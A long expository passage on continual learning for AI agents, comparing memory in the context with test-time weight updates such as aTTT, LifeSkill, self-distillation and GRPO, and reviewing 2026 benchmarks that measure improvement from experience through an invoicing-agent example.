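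The analogy is convincing for the saxophone because playing depends on movements that people can hardly put into words. With a payment policy, though, the agent has what it needs once the owner has stated the policy. In the ATLAS experiment without a teacher, the student was in much the same position as the next person in the line. It did better with the notes than without them, but still got 59 of the 100 questions wrong. Notes probably work worst for wishes that the owner can't easily state, such as what makes a reminder sound polite.

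Patel saw this when he asked a model to draft an essay passage by passage. Its first paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them. After about four paragraphs its suggestions became good, but it lost this grasp of his style when the session ended. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that Patel could start each session with a selection of such examples. If that worked, the model could learn a style that Patel had never described, though somebody would still have to choose the examples. Patel's anecdote also suggests that a model can learn a person's preferences within a single task, though he had to rewrite about four paragraphs first.

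### What Amodei and Douglas predicted

Dario Amodei has been more optimistic than Patel. According to Transformer, he said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was not as difficult as it seemed. In an interview with Patel in February 2026, he described in-context learning as similar to how a person learns on the job, but somewhat weaker and more short-term. He thought that training and in-context learning together "may just be enough" for AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a data center", although he wasn't certain.

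Amodei said that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. Epoch AI's figure for a million tokens is much shorter, at half an hour, because a screenshot takes up far more room than the few words that matter on it. Patel objected that models get worse when their context becomes very long. Amodei replied that this can happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than it later has to handle, and called longer contexts an engineering problem.

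They also disagreed about why coding agents do so well. Amodei said that users of Claude Code rarely complain that the model hasn't spent a year at their company, because it can read the whole codebase into its context. Patel answered that programmers have an unusual advantage, since the code stores much of what a new colleague needs to learn. The invoicing agent has only part of this advantage, because code rarely records the owner's reasons.

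When Patel asked how soon an AI could match a human video editor who had worked with him for six months, Amodei guessed one to three years, at roughly even odds. He also saw a good chance that Anthropic would solve continual learning within a year or two. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026), his colleague Sholto Douglas went further, saying on the podcast No Priors that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

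Whether Douglas turns out to be right depends on what counts as a solution. Two respondents to the survey *Perspectives on Continual Learning* objected that its definition seemed to require changes to the weights and to exclude a model that writes skills for itself.

The laboratories' recent products and publications concentrate on stored text. Claude Code, Codex and ChatGPT all carry notes or summaries from one session to the next. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) describes how hard it is to decide what is worth remembering before the agent knows what comes next. Its remedy is "dreaming", a process that organises the agent's memory and corrects mistakes in it. Patel uses the same word for a far more ambitious process, in which a model builds simulations of its work, practises in them and changes its own weights.

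## Learning by changing the model's weights during the work

When an agent's weights change as it works, what it learns affects every later prediction and takes up no room in its context. The agent therefore doesn't have to find the right note when it needs it.

### What one update does

Suppose the harness trains the invoicing agent on the sentence "Credit notes have their own number series." The model goes through the sentence and gives a probability to each token that comes next. If it gives "own" a probability of 0.1, the loss for that token is −log 0.1, or 2.3. The training procedure then calculates, for each weight, which direction of change would reduce the loss, and moves all of them a small distance:

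θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η × ∇L(xₖ, θₖ)

Here xₖ is the text for update k, L is the average loss over its tokens, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. After the update, the model might give "own" a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.6. The model is now more likely to write this sentence, but that doesn't show that it will number credit notes correctly.

In principle, θ could include every weight in the model, but the agent systems described below change only a low-rank adapter, a small correction added to the model's large matrices. Once the harness loads the new weights into the running model, they can influence the agent's next action.

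Training on text makes every token in it more likely, whether or not the text is right. Reinforcement learning uses outcomes instead. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model attempts the same task several times, and the procedure compares each attempt's score R with the group's average μ and standard deviation σ:

A = (R − μ) / σ

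If one attempt in four succeeds, it gets an A of 1.73 and the three failures get −0.58 each. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempt more likely and the tokens in the failed attempts less likely. The invoicing agent could practise like this by importing the same ten invoices into a test database four times, but it can't send one customer four different reminders to learn which is least offensive.

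Self-distillation trains a model on its own better-informed predictions. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method in which one model is both teacher and student. The student writes an answer from the ordinary prompt. The teacher has extra information in its context, such as a demonstration, and gives its own probabilities for each token the student wrote. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. For example, the teacher's context could include the owner's remark about credit notes while the student's does not. If the training worked, the agent would behave as though the remark were still in its context. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method that gives the teacher the correct answer to a mathematics problem.

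### Training on the record of the current task

Agents often get worse during long tasks. They return to places they have already searched, repeat actions that failed and abandon approaches that were working. *No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a method called Agentic Test-Time Training (aTTT), which updates the agent's weights during the task to prevent this decline.

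After every five steps, the harness selects a short text and makes two small training steps on it. The text can be the agent's latest message, the latest observation from the environment, or a progress note that the model writes in a separate call. The training changes an adapter that belongs to this episode alone and stays in use until the episode ends, when the harness discards it.

This creates a loop, because the updated model helps produce the text for the next update. As long as the agent keeps discovering things, each update contains something new. But if it keeps opening the same empty drawer, the harness trains it on messages about opening that drawer, which makes it more likely to do so again. Wang and colleagues found that the training text became repetitive early in failed episodes and stayed that way, while in successful episodes it continued to include new material.

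KL divergence measures how far training has moved the model's predictions from those of the original, and is zero when the two models predict the same thing. In failed episodes, it rose above 2.0 if the harness trained on all text equally. With aTTT, it stayed below 0.5.

The remedy is to give repeated text less weight in training. For each token, the harness looks at the three-token phrases that contain it and counts how often the most frequent one appeared in earlier updates. If that count is f, the token's weight is

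w = max(0.05, 1 / (1 + f))

A token in a new phrase has a weight of 1. If the phrase has appeared three times before, the weight is 0.25, and after 19 appearances it reaches the minimum of 0.05. If the agent writes its usual sentence about opening a drawer, but this time the drawer contains a key, the words about the key keep their full weight. A filter that skipped the whole message would lose them.

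This rule could cause trouble if the training text included messages from a person. An owner usually repeats an instruction because the agent ignored it the first time, but under aTTT the repeated instruction would count for less. Wang and colleagues had no reason to deal with this, since nobody talks to the agent in their benchmarks.

### What aTTT improved

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 140 household games in ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps per game, so each episode had room for about ten updates. The table shows the percentage of games won, averaged over three runs, when the training text was the agent's own messages:

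| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.9 | 22.4 | 50.7 |
| Training once, before the game | 2.6 | 22.6 | 52.4 |
| Training during the game, all text weighted equally | 2.1 | 22.1 | 53.1 |
| The same, but skipping repetitive messages | 3.1 | 23.8 | 53.8 |
| aTTT | 3.6 | 24.3 | 55.7 |

The largest gain, 5.0 points, is seven more games out of 140. It is about three times its standard error, so it probably isn't luck. aTTT's 2.6-point lead over equally weighted training is only about one standard error and would not be convincing alone, but aTTT beat equal weighting in all nine combinations of model and text source.

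On 150 software problems from SWE-bench Lite, aTTT raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B from 57.8 to 62.7 per cent, and that of the 9B model from 35.6 to 38.4 per cent. The 27B model gained nothing on ALFWorld with the same adapter size. Wang and colleagues explain that it was already stable in these shorter tasks, while the smallest model was too weak to benefit much. They conclude that aTTT mainly preserves abilities a model already has and doesn't teach it new ones. The games that the 9B model won only with aTTT support this. In those games, the agents with and without training repeated themselves about equally at first but diverged after step 21. The trained agent finished in 26.3 steps on average, while the untrained agent used all 50.

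An agent that stays on course would need fewer corrections from the firm's owner. It would not reduce the 300 decisions that depend on the owner's wishes, because aTTT gets no information about those wishes. But if the agent had learned the owner's policy from an answer on Monday, training might help it keep following that policy on Thursday.

Wang and colleagues also compared training the 9B model on its progress notes with putting the notes in its context. With notes in its context, the model won 49.3 per cent of the games, slightly fewer than with no notes. Training on notes of the same kind raised the figure to 54.3 per cent. So where an agent stores a lesson can affect how well it performs, even when the wording is the same. But this is a single comparison, and the agent could still see the history of the game in both versions, so the notes in the context may have added little besides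 clutter.

### Separate weights for each user

If each user's agent changed all its weights, the provider would need a full copy of the model for every user. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. With adapters, the provider can keep one shared copy of the model and store only a small set of corrections for each user.

Wang and colleagues ran 16 episodes at once in this way. One set of processors generated the agents' actions while another trained the adapters and loaded each new version in less than a tenth of a second. All 140 games took 28.3 minutes, 1.9 times as long as the 14.6 minutes they took without training. Training and playing one episode at a time took 186 minutes. Because aTTT also needed processors for training, it may have raised the cost of computing by more than a factor of 1.9.

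Serving 16 episodes is also much easier than serving millions of customers, each with an adapter that changes several times an hour. A provider would have to store every version that a customer might want to return to, and could not test each one before deploying it. For an agent that works on one firm's invoices for weeks, storage would be a minor expense, but training might not be, since it continues for as long as the agent works.

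### How LifeSkill turns advice into weights

Because aTTT discards its adapter, the next episode starts from scratch. *Learning While Acting* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) describes LifeSkill, which instead keeps its changes from one task to the next. LifeSkill uses two copies of the same model with separate adapters. One copy carries out tasks, and the other writes advice after failures.

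In one example, the agent had to query a library database for years in which the number of books "exceeds 5 but is fewer than 10". It asked for counts between 5 and 9, which wrongly included 5. The second copy read the failed attempt and advised that "exceeds" and "fewer than" require strict inequalities. With this advice in its context, the agent asked for counts above 5 and below 10, and a program confirmed the answer was correct.

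LifeSkill then deletes the advice from the record of each successful attempt, and the harness trains the first copy to produce that attempt from the original request alone. This resembles self-distillation, since the model learns to do without advice what it could first do only with it. Unlike self-distillation, LifeSkill trains only on successful attempts, because success shows that the advice worked.

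The copy that writes advice learns as well. After a failure it proposes several pieces of advice, and the agent tries each one several times. The harness scores each piece by the fraction of attempts that succeed, compares the scores using the same formula as GRPO, and makes better advice more likely. Mao and colleagues obtained their best results with four pieces of advice and four attempts at each, or 16 practice attempts for every failed task. With one piece of advice and one attempt, accuracy on the database tasks was 25 per cent instead of 82. One reason is that a single piece of advice always scores the group's average, so the copy that writes advice learns nothing from it.

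All the methods in this table used Llama-3.1-8B, and the figures are percentages of tasks solved:

| Method | Databases | Operating system | Knowledge graph | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 16 | 44 | 27 | 29 |
| Group Self-Consistency, with four past experiences in the context | 63 | 49 | 36 | 49 |
| Fine-tuning on successful attempts | 70 | 51 | 35 | 52 |
| DAPO, reinforcement learning without advice | 64 | 53 | 28 | 48 |
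| LifeSkill | 82 | 64 | 32 | 59 |

The size of the improvement on databases, from 16 to 82 per cent, depends a lot on the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B solved 74 per cent of the same tasks without help, and LifeSkill raised this to 83. Storing the lessons in the agent's own weights added only three or four points. When Mao and colleagues left out that step but kept the second copy, accuracy was still 79 per cent on databases and 60 per cent on operating system tasks. Learning to write useful advice, which the agent then read in its context, contributed more. Retries after a failure, which the model alone didn't get, also help with the current tasks.

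LifeSkill needs a program that can tell success from failure. For a reminder to a customer of thirty years, the owner would have to do the judging instead, and probably wouldn't want to review 16 drafts after every mistake.

### Deciding which step deserves credit

LifeSkill did worst on the knowledge graph tasks, in which the agent answers questions by following links between facts. Mao and colleagues suggest that these tasks take more steps, so a single verdict at the end provides less guidance. If an attempt has 40 steps and fails, the verdict doesn't show whether the mistake was in step 3 or step 38. If the attempt succeeds, training makes all 40 steps more likely, including any that were useless.

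When successes are rare, there may be nothing to learn from. If an agent succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts, all four attempts in a group of four will fail about 81 per cent of the time. Every attempt then scores the same as the average, so GRPO makes no change. At a success rate of 30 per cent, all four fail in only 24 per cent of groups.

More attempts make it more likely that a group will include both successes and failures, but they take more computation. Developers can also score intermediate steps, if they know which ones matter. Self-distillation is promising because the teacher assigns a probability to every token the student writes. A teacher that can see the right answer may assign a low probability to the student's first mistake, so the student can learn where it went wrong even if every attempt failed. However, someone has to provide the answer. In the invoicing job, the owner's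 explanation of a mistake could be used in place of the answer, and would contain much more information than just marking the work "wrong".

### Why a correction in the weights may apply too narrowly

A model can often use a fact more flexibly when the fact is in its context than after training on it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, mainly with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on invented facts or put the same facts into its context, then asked questions that required it to draw a conclusion from them.

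One collection described fictional celebrities. For some of them, the training text always gave the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". In the test, the model had to match a description to one of four names. With the facts in its context, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, although random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. It had learned which names tended to follow a description in the training text, and chose those names regardless of the question.

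The gap was smaller in other tests. In one, the model learned that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to conclude that glon are less dangerous than femp. In another, Lampinen and colleagues took a system of 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the words with nonsense, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals in this test, probably because related facts pointed to the same answer. But when the model knew only which larger category something belonged to and had to infer its other properties, putting the facts in context hardly helped.

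Suppose the owner says that customers of thirty years get a phone call instead of a reminder, and the harness trains the agent on that sentence. The agent may answer correctly when asked what such customers get. But when it writes the program that sends reminders, it has to work out which customers to leave out, and it may not recall the fact when it starts from the reminders instead of the customers. It would be more likely to make the connection if the sentence were in its context.

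As a remedy, Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the facts in its context and write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, which they added to the training text before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the enlarged text often gave better results than having the facts in context. The harness could do the same with the owner's correction and train the model on statements such as "the reminder program must skip customers who joined before 1996". These statements can spell out what follows from the owner's words, but they can't supply what the owner didn't say, such as whether a customer of 29 years gets a phone call too.

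The evidence has limits. Gemini 1.5 Flash is now an old model, and Lampinen and colleagues note that the nonsense words may have made the tasks harder. Most of the tests were about facts, although a preliminary experiment with an invented mathematical procedure gave similar results. Wang and colleagues found an advantage for weights in ALFWorld, but their agent had to keep to a course of action rather than draw a new conclusion from a fact.

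A later paper, *Programming by Backprop* (2025), claims that in fine-tuning, one instruction can teach a model as much as 100 examples, which would suit an owner who prefers stating rules to correcting drafts. But *Latent learning*, a follow-up by several of the researchers behind the Gemini experiments, argues that a memory of individual episodes complements learning in the weights because the model can reuse those episodes more flexibly. On that view, the agent should keep the owner's remark in a note even after training on it.

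### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

Mao and colleagues measured catastrophic forgetting by testing their agents again on earlier tasks after the last update. Scores on the database tasks fell by 15.6 points with fine-tuning on successful attempts, 10.4 with LifeSkill and 4.2 with DAPO. LifeSkill still got more of the earlier tasks right than DAPO did, 70.8 per cent compared with 60.4, because it had learned more to begin with. The test covered only earlier tasks of the same kind, so it would not have shown whether the agents had become worse at other kinds, such as writing letters.

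Training a model on text it produced itself can limit forgetting. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* cites earlier findings to this effect as a reason for having the student model write the answers. This probably works because the existing weights already make such text fairly likely, so the update has less to change. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* describes near-seamless learning without forgetting as a claim made for these methods, and that caution is appropriate.

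A network can also lose its plasticity, the ability to learn anything new. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* that standard networks trained on one task after another gradually lost plasticity, until they learned no better than a shallow network. Many units in such a network stop responding to any input, and some weights grow so large that an ordinary update barely affects them. The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly gives a few of the least useful units new random weights. These units have no effect on the output at first, so they don't disturb what the network already does.

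These networks were much smaller than language models and learned tasks such as recognising images and controlling a simulated walking robot. The problem may be less serious for an adapter that changes a few hundred times during an invoicing job than for a network that trains for years. In aTTT the problem can't build up because every episode begins with a new adapter, but this also means the agent keeps nothing for the next job.

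### Models built to learn at several speeds

Liang thought that an agent would need a new kind of architecture for novelty to fall during a task. Researchers at Google have proposed some in which part of the network trains itself as it reads. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, add a small network that serves as long-term memory. It learns to associate pieces of the input with one another, and changes most when the input surprises it:

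Sₜ = ηₜ × Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ × ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

M stands for the memory's weights, xₜ for the current input and ℓ for the memory's error on it. A large error produces a large gradient, and therefore a large change S. The first term carries over part of the previous surprise, so the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising event. η sets how much of the old surprise remains, and θ sets the influence of the new one. The full design also lets old contents fade. According to Behrouz and colleagues, Titans can handle inputs of more than two million tokens.

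This memory doesn't necessarily last. *ATLAS* (2025) describes a similar architecture and is unrelated to the teacher and student system of the same name. It notes that typically no learning carries over once the memory is cleared, so it uses the term "test time memorization" instead of "test time training".

An independent test was less encouraging. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the system from its description because the original code wasn't public. The memory helped in several tasks, such as predicting which film a person would watch next. But when they froze the rest of the network and let only the memory learn from new articles, scores for filling in missing words changed by less than a thousandth over 50 rounds of training and then slowly declined. They suspect that the frozen part couldn't use what the memory had learned. Their models were only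 about 5.5 per cent accurate on this task even after normal training, so the result may not hold for larger models.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from one memory to several. In a transformer, the standard design of language models, the record of the context changes with every token, while the weights never change in use. The paper's design, Hope, adds blocks of weights that change at intervals between these extremes, such as every 512 or 2,048 tokens. Fast blocks adapt quickly but also forget quickly. A slower block may still contain what a fast one has lost and can pass it back.

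In one experiment, models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material they received during use. When an ordinary model received the two languages one after the other, its performance fell almost to its level from training alone. Given the same sequence, Hope with three additional levels of memory nearly matched the ordinary model's performance when it learned one language at a time. Learning two languages in a row is a bit like working through two phases of a project, where the agent has to learn the rules for reminders without forgetting those for old records.

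The same study shows what such memories do badly. These figures come from small models that Behrouz and colleagues trained from scratch:

| Model | Average on language and reasoning tests | Finding one number in 16,000 tokens | Finding the right line among many similar ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 53.4 | 94.2 | 61.4 |
| Titans | 56.8 | 75.4 | 8.2 |
| Hope | 58.0 | 78.2 | 14.8 |
| Hope with a transformer's attention | | 94.4 | 60.8 |

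Titans and Hope compress what they read, which seems to help with general language tasks but makes exact details harder to recover. The last version keeps the transformer's attention, the mechanism that looks up earlier tokens directly, and finds details about as well as the transformer does. An invoicing agent would need to recall details exactly, because sending a reminder after 12 days instead of 21 would be a mistake.

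Behrouz and colleagues say that Hope has not solved catastrophic forgetting in general. They see forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, since a network of limited size has to lose some stored information to make room for new information.

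## Experiments that measure improvement from experience

An agent that does better on Thursday than on Monday may have learned something, or Thursday's work may have been easier. To tell the difference, researchers need a sequence of related tasks where what the agent learns early helps it later. They must score each task before the agent learns from the result, because a later score might only show that it remembers the answer. They must also run the same agent on the same tasks again, wiping its memory before each one. If the agent completes 60 per cent of the tasks with its memory and 45 per cent without it, experience accounts for 15 percentage points of its success rate.

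Ordinary benchmarks don't include this comparison, so a strong model can score well on them without learning anything. In 2026 several groups built tests that include it.

### How much a memory of earlier work helps

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measure learning as a share of the room for improvement. If an agent's average score is r₁ with memory and r₀ without it, and the highest possible score is r_max, then

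gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25 per cent.

The benchmark covers six kinds of work: programming, database queries, radio monitoring, sales forecasts, the study of disease outbreaks, and poker. In each, the tasks share something that a model can't know from its training. In the database work, for example, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose tables and columns have cryptic names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the names and formats change, so some of what it has learned becomes wrong. Two or three specialists reviewed each kind of work to check that it was realistic and that what an agent learned in early tasks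 would help with later ones.

The table shows gains in per cent, with 95 per cent confidence intervals where Asawa and colleagues give them:

| Model | Whole history in the context | Notes the model writes itself | Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | ACE, which maintains a playbook | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | | | 23.9 ± 5.7 (Claude Code) |
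| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 14.6 (Codex) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | | | |

Every system in the table did better with its memory than without it. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the plain history works better than using systems designed to manage memory. The strongest evidence for this is the result for ACE, which gained less than half as much as the plain history with GPT-5.4 and cost more than three times as much to run. But Mem0 did as well as the plain history at the same cost, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained slightly more from its own notes than from the plain history, though the confidence intervals overlap.

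In the StepLearn experiments, by contrast, keeping the history itself did much worse than written rules on both websites and household tasks. One possible reason is that StepLearn's agents ran on weaker models, which may be worse at finding what they need in a long record. The sequences in Continual Learning Bench are also fairly short, at some tens of tasks each. A plain history seems to work well while it fits into the context and the model can find what it needs in it, but the history of an invoicing job with 1,000 decisions might not meet either condition.

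Memory sometimes did harm. Asawa and colleagues saw agents form a wrong belief early and keep it even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Memory systems also stored false generalisations and outdated facts. In the outbreak studies, no system found the pattern that connected one study with the next, although the specialists had judged it learnable.

What counts as learning also varies between the tests. In the radio task, the agent receives scans of a frequency band and has to list all the transmitters that use it, including any that are currently silent. It can list the silent ones with little more than a good record of earlier scans. It would be harder to learn from a handful of examples how a firm sets its discounts.

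Asawa and colleagues also separated the gain on the first task after a change of conditions from the gain on the tasks that followed. GPT-5.4 with its whole history gained almost nothing on the first task, but adapted once it had seen the new conditions. A project in which nothing carries over from one phase to the next would produce much the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the most across changes when it wrote its own notes, even though its total gain was lower than with the whole history.

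### Different changes call for different methods

An invoicing agent has to learn new lessons without losing old ones, but it must also drop a lesson when the owner changes the wait before sending reminders from 21 days to 14. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods, mainly with the small model Qwen3-8B, and found that a method can do one of these tasks well and the other badly. Some methods rewrote the instructions in the model's context, some changed its weights, and two compressed what it had read.

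In one experiment, the model learned three unrelated subjects in a row: tool use, question answering in finance, and biology. GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions, improved its finance results by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once the model moved on to biology. Self-distillation was the only method that left the model at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

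Another experiment used Wikipedia facts that changed between November 2025 and February 2026, and others that stayed the same. Self-distillation did badly, and its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method pulls the model towards its own earlier predictions, which protects old skills but apparently interferes with replacing single facts. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, was the only weight-changing method that learned new facts without a matching loss of old ones. It did poorly in a third experiment, on predicting share prices, where the feedback was mostly noise.

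Harrington and colleagues didn't include a plain history among their eight methods, so their results neither confirm nor contradict those of Asawa and colleagues.

They also gave agents chains of dependent steps in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised the success rate of a larger Qwen model on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. For the small model, they instead used training on records of a stronger agent's successful attempts. It then completed 60 per cent of single steps, 40 per cent of three-step chains, 20 per cent of five-step chains and 6.7 per cent of ten-step chains.

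A constant success rate of 74 per cent per step would produce almost the same figures for chains of three, five and ten steps. Training had improved the agent before the chain began, but the figures don't show that it became more reliable as the chain went on, even though it could see its own earlier steps.

*AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can extract a reusable insight from earlier puzzles. Qwen 3.6 Plus improved most clearly, scoring 12.57 points higher with earlier solutions than without them on the same puzzles. But every model did far better when it received hints. The models could evidently use an insight that someone gave them, but had more trouble finding it in their own experience. The owner of the firm would have to write each such hint as an additional instruction.

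### Learning in the context, in the weights or in both

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Apple and the University of California, San Diego, compared the two ways of learning under the same conditions. An agent running on the model Qwen3.5-9B attempted 109 tasks in four environments. It had to fix 22 faults in xarray, a Python library, complete 21 tasks in simulated apps and 22 measurement tasks in a simulated laboratory, and repair 44 faulty queries to a financial database. The agent went through each environment's tasks in five different random orders.

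The agent began each task with 16 separate attempts, and only these counted towards its score. An automatic grader then reported which attempts had succeeded and gave brief feedback, such as how many tests had passed. After learning from this, the agent practised the same task in 16 more attempts (32 for self-distillation), which were not scored, before moving on. Its score on a task therefore depended only on what it had learned from earlier tasks.

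Learning in the context meant keeping complete records of earlier attempts, up to about 76,000 tokens. The most successful policy kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding records when the space ran out. For learning in the weights, the researchers trained an adapter with either GRPO or self-distillation. The figures are percentages of successful attempts:

| Method | Software | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
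|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Best context policy | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Best context policy and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

The records in the context added 20.6 points to the average, and GRPO alone added 8.2. Both gains are large compared with the standard errors of 1 point or less. Adding GRPO to the best context policy brought only another 2.2 points, which could be luck. But GRPO added 6.3 points to a policy that also kept failed attempts and, like the best policy, stopped adding records when the context was full. It helped that policy in all 20 combinations of environment and order. The evidence for combining the two methods is therefore better than the last two rows suggest, though the size of the benefit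 depends on what the context contains. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite a study of an instruction-following task in which changing the weights worked better than adding to the context, so adding to the context may not be the better method everywhere.

Much of the learning in context happened very early. When the agent also kept failed attempts, the records of about three software tasks filled the available space, and the harness added no more. The agent's weights were fixed too, so it couldn't have learned anything from the last 17 or so tasks. It still succeeded in 35.6 per cent of its attempts over the whole sequence, compared with 13.4 per cent without memory. If an agent learned an owner's wishes in this way, novelty would drop sharply at first and then level off.

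### What the agent had learned

Mirtaheri and colleagues counted how often the agent looked things up. In the app tasks, where it could consult documentation on how to operate each app, lookups fell rapidly towards zero over the sequence when the agent had records of earlier tasks in its context. With GRPO alone, they stayed close to the level of the agent that didn't learn. The agent with records also read less code in the software tasks and looked around less in the laboratory. In this sense, the environments became less novel to it.

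The app tasks made this fairly easy because all 21 were variants of seven templates, three for each, so a later task often closely resembled one the agent had already practised.

Some of the improvement had little to do with the environment. The researchers also gave an agent its records from one environment before it worked in another. Records from any of the other three environments improved its results on the software tasks, even though the laboratory records, for example, contained nothing about xarray. The agent may have learned from the other records to finish in time, since records in the context had reduced the number of unfinished attempts in every environment. On the app tasks, records from other environments made its results worse.

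In the database tasks, the agent could run exploratory queries before submitting a repair, and without memory it usually did. With records of earlier tasks in its context, it increasingly submitted a repair without looking at the data. By the last task in one of the task orders, it did so in all 16 attempts. Combining the records with GRPO training gradually led the agent to run queries again.

This could matter in the invoicing job. In one task from the apps, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people, or $29.75 each. In an attempt described by Mirtaheri and colleagues, the agent with records requested $31.25 from each of the other three and finished without checking. When also trained with GRPO, the agent calculated the right amount and read the requests back before finishing. All 16 attempts with both records and GRPO succeeded, compared with 10 with records alone.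 This was only one task, and the researchers caution that they haven't shown that the extra checks caused the better results.

An owner who saw only that an agent was asking fewer questions couldn't tell whether it had learned the answers or learned to do without them.

The last database task also had an unstated requirement. The agent had to count loans for gold cards and for all other cards. The agents that Mirtaheri and colleagues describe in detail found the right numbers, 16 and 154, but listed the gold cards first. The grader required them second, although the request didn't mention any order, and it rejected all 64 attempts under four methods. The agents couldn't have discovered this grading rule by querying the database, and experience with 43 earlier tasks hadn't revealed it either.

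### Robots that need fewer interventions

Robotics researchers have recorded how often a person has to step in while a robot learns. In 2024 Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, described HIL-SERL, a system in which a person watches a robot arm practise a task, such as inserting a memory module into a circuit board, and takes over when it goes wrong. The robot learns from these corrections as well as from its own attempts. The researchers reported nearly perfect success after one to two and a half hours of training, and the person had to intervene less and less often as training went on.

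This looks like the decline that Liang says no current system shows, except that the goal of the robot's task stays the same throughout, since the module always belongs in the same slot. The person shows the robot how to move but doesn't tell it anything new about the result they want. The equivalent in the invoicing job would be correcting a wrong tax sum.

The robot also repeats one short task many times, while the agent builds the invoicing system once. The number of interventions depends partly on the person, who may take over at the slightest wobble in the first ten minutes but wait longer after an hour.

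Liang uses "novelty" to mean only uncertainty about what the person intends. Neither the robot experiment nor the one with the agent that stopped consulting its documentation measured this uncertainty, so their results don't contradict Liang. They would if novelty included everything a system doesn't yet know how to do.

### Why a successful retry is weak evidence

The assignments in the *Continual Learning Exam* are closer to delegated office work, and some depend on preferences that a user expressed earlier. Seventeen combinations of a model and a harness attempted all 120 tasks, each with five levels. In one run, the agent could submit its work once per level. In a second run, an agent that failed was told which category of requirements it had missed and could revise its work once.

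The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2 per cent of the 600 levels in the first run and 47.7 per cent in the second. In the second run it completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. The median improvement across the 17 systems was 5.3 points. Claude Sonnet 5 improved the most, from 27.0 to 40.2 per cent.

These scores are low partly because a submission must meet every requirement to pass a level, and levels have about 27 requirements on average. An agent that met each one 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 44 per cent of levels. The grader, also a language model, agreed with human judges on 96.9 per cent of individual requirements. If the disagreements were scattered at random, more than half of all submissions would contain at least one. Marking errors probably lower the scores more often than they raise them, because a single wrongly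 failed requirement can fail good work, while bad work usually has several faults and would fail even if the grader missed one.

The benchmark's results don't include a control without memory. The agents kept their notes in both runs, so the comparison measures the combined effect of feedback and a second chance. A second chance helps even an agent that learns nothing. Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 79.2 per cent of first levels with one submission and 85.8 per cent with a second chance. A fresh attempt after each failure, with the same 79.2 per cent chance of success, would have raised the pass rate to 95.7 per cent. The levels it failed were presumably harder than average, so a fresh attempt would not have helped that much, but luck alone could still explain the whole improvement.

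The rules then magnify the improvement. When an agent fails a level, all later levels of that task also count as failures. Passing a level on the second attempt lets the agent try the next one, so its overall score can rise by more than one level even if it learned nothing it could use again.

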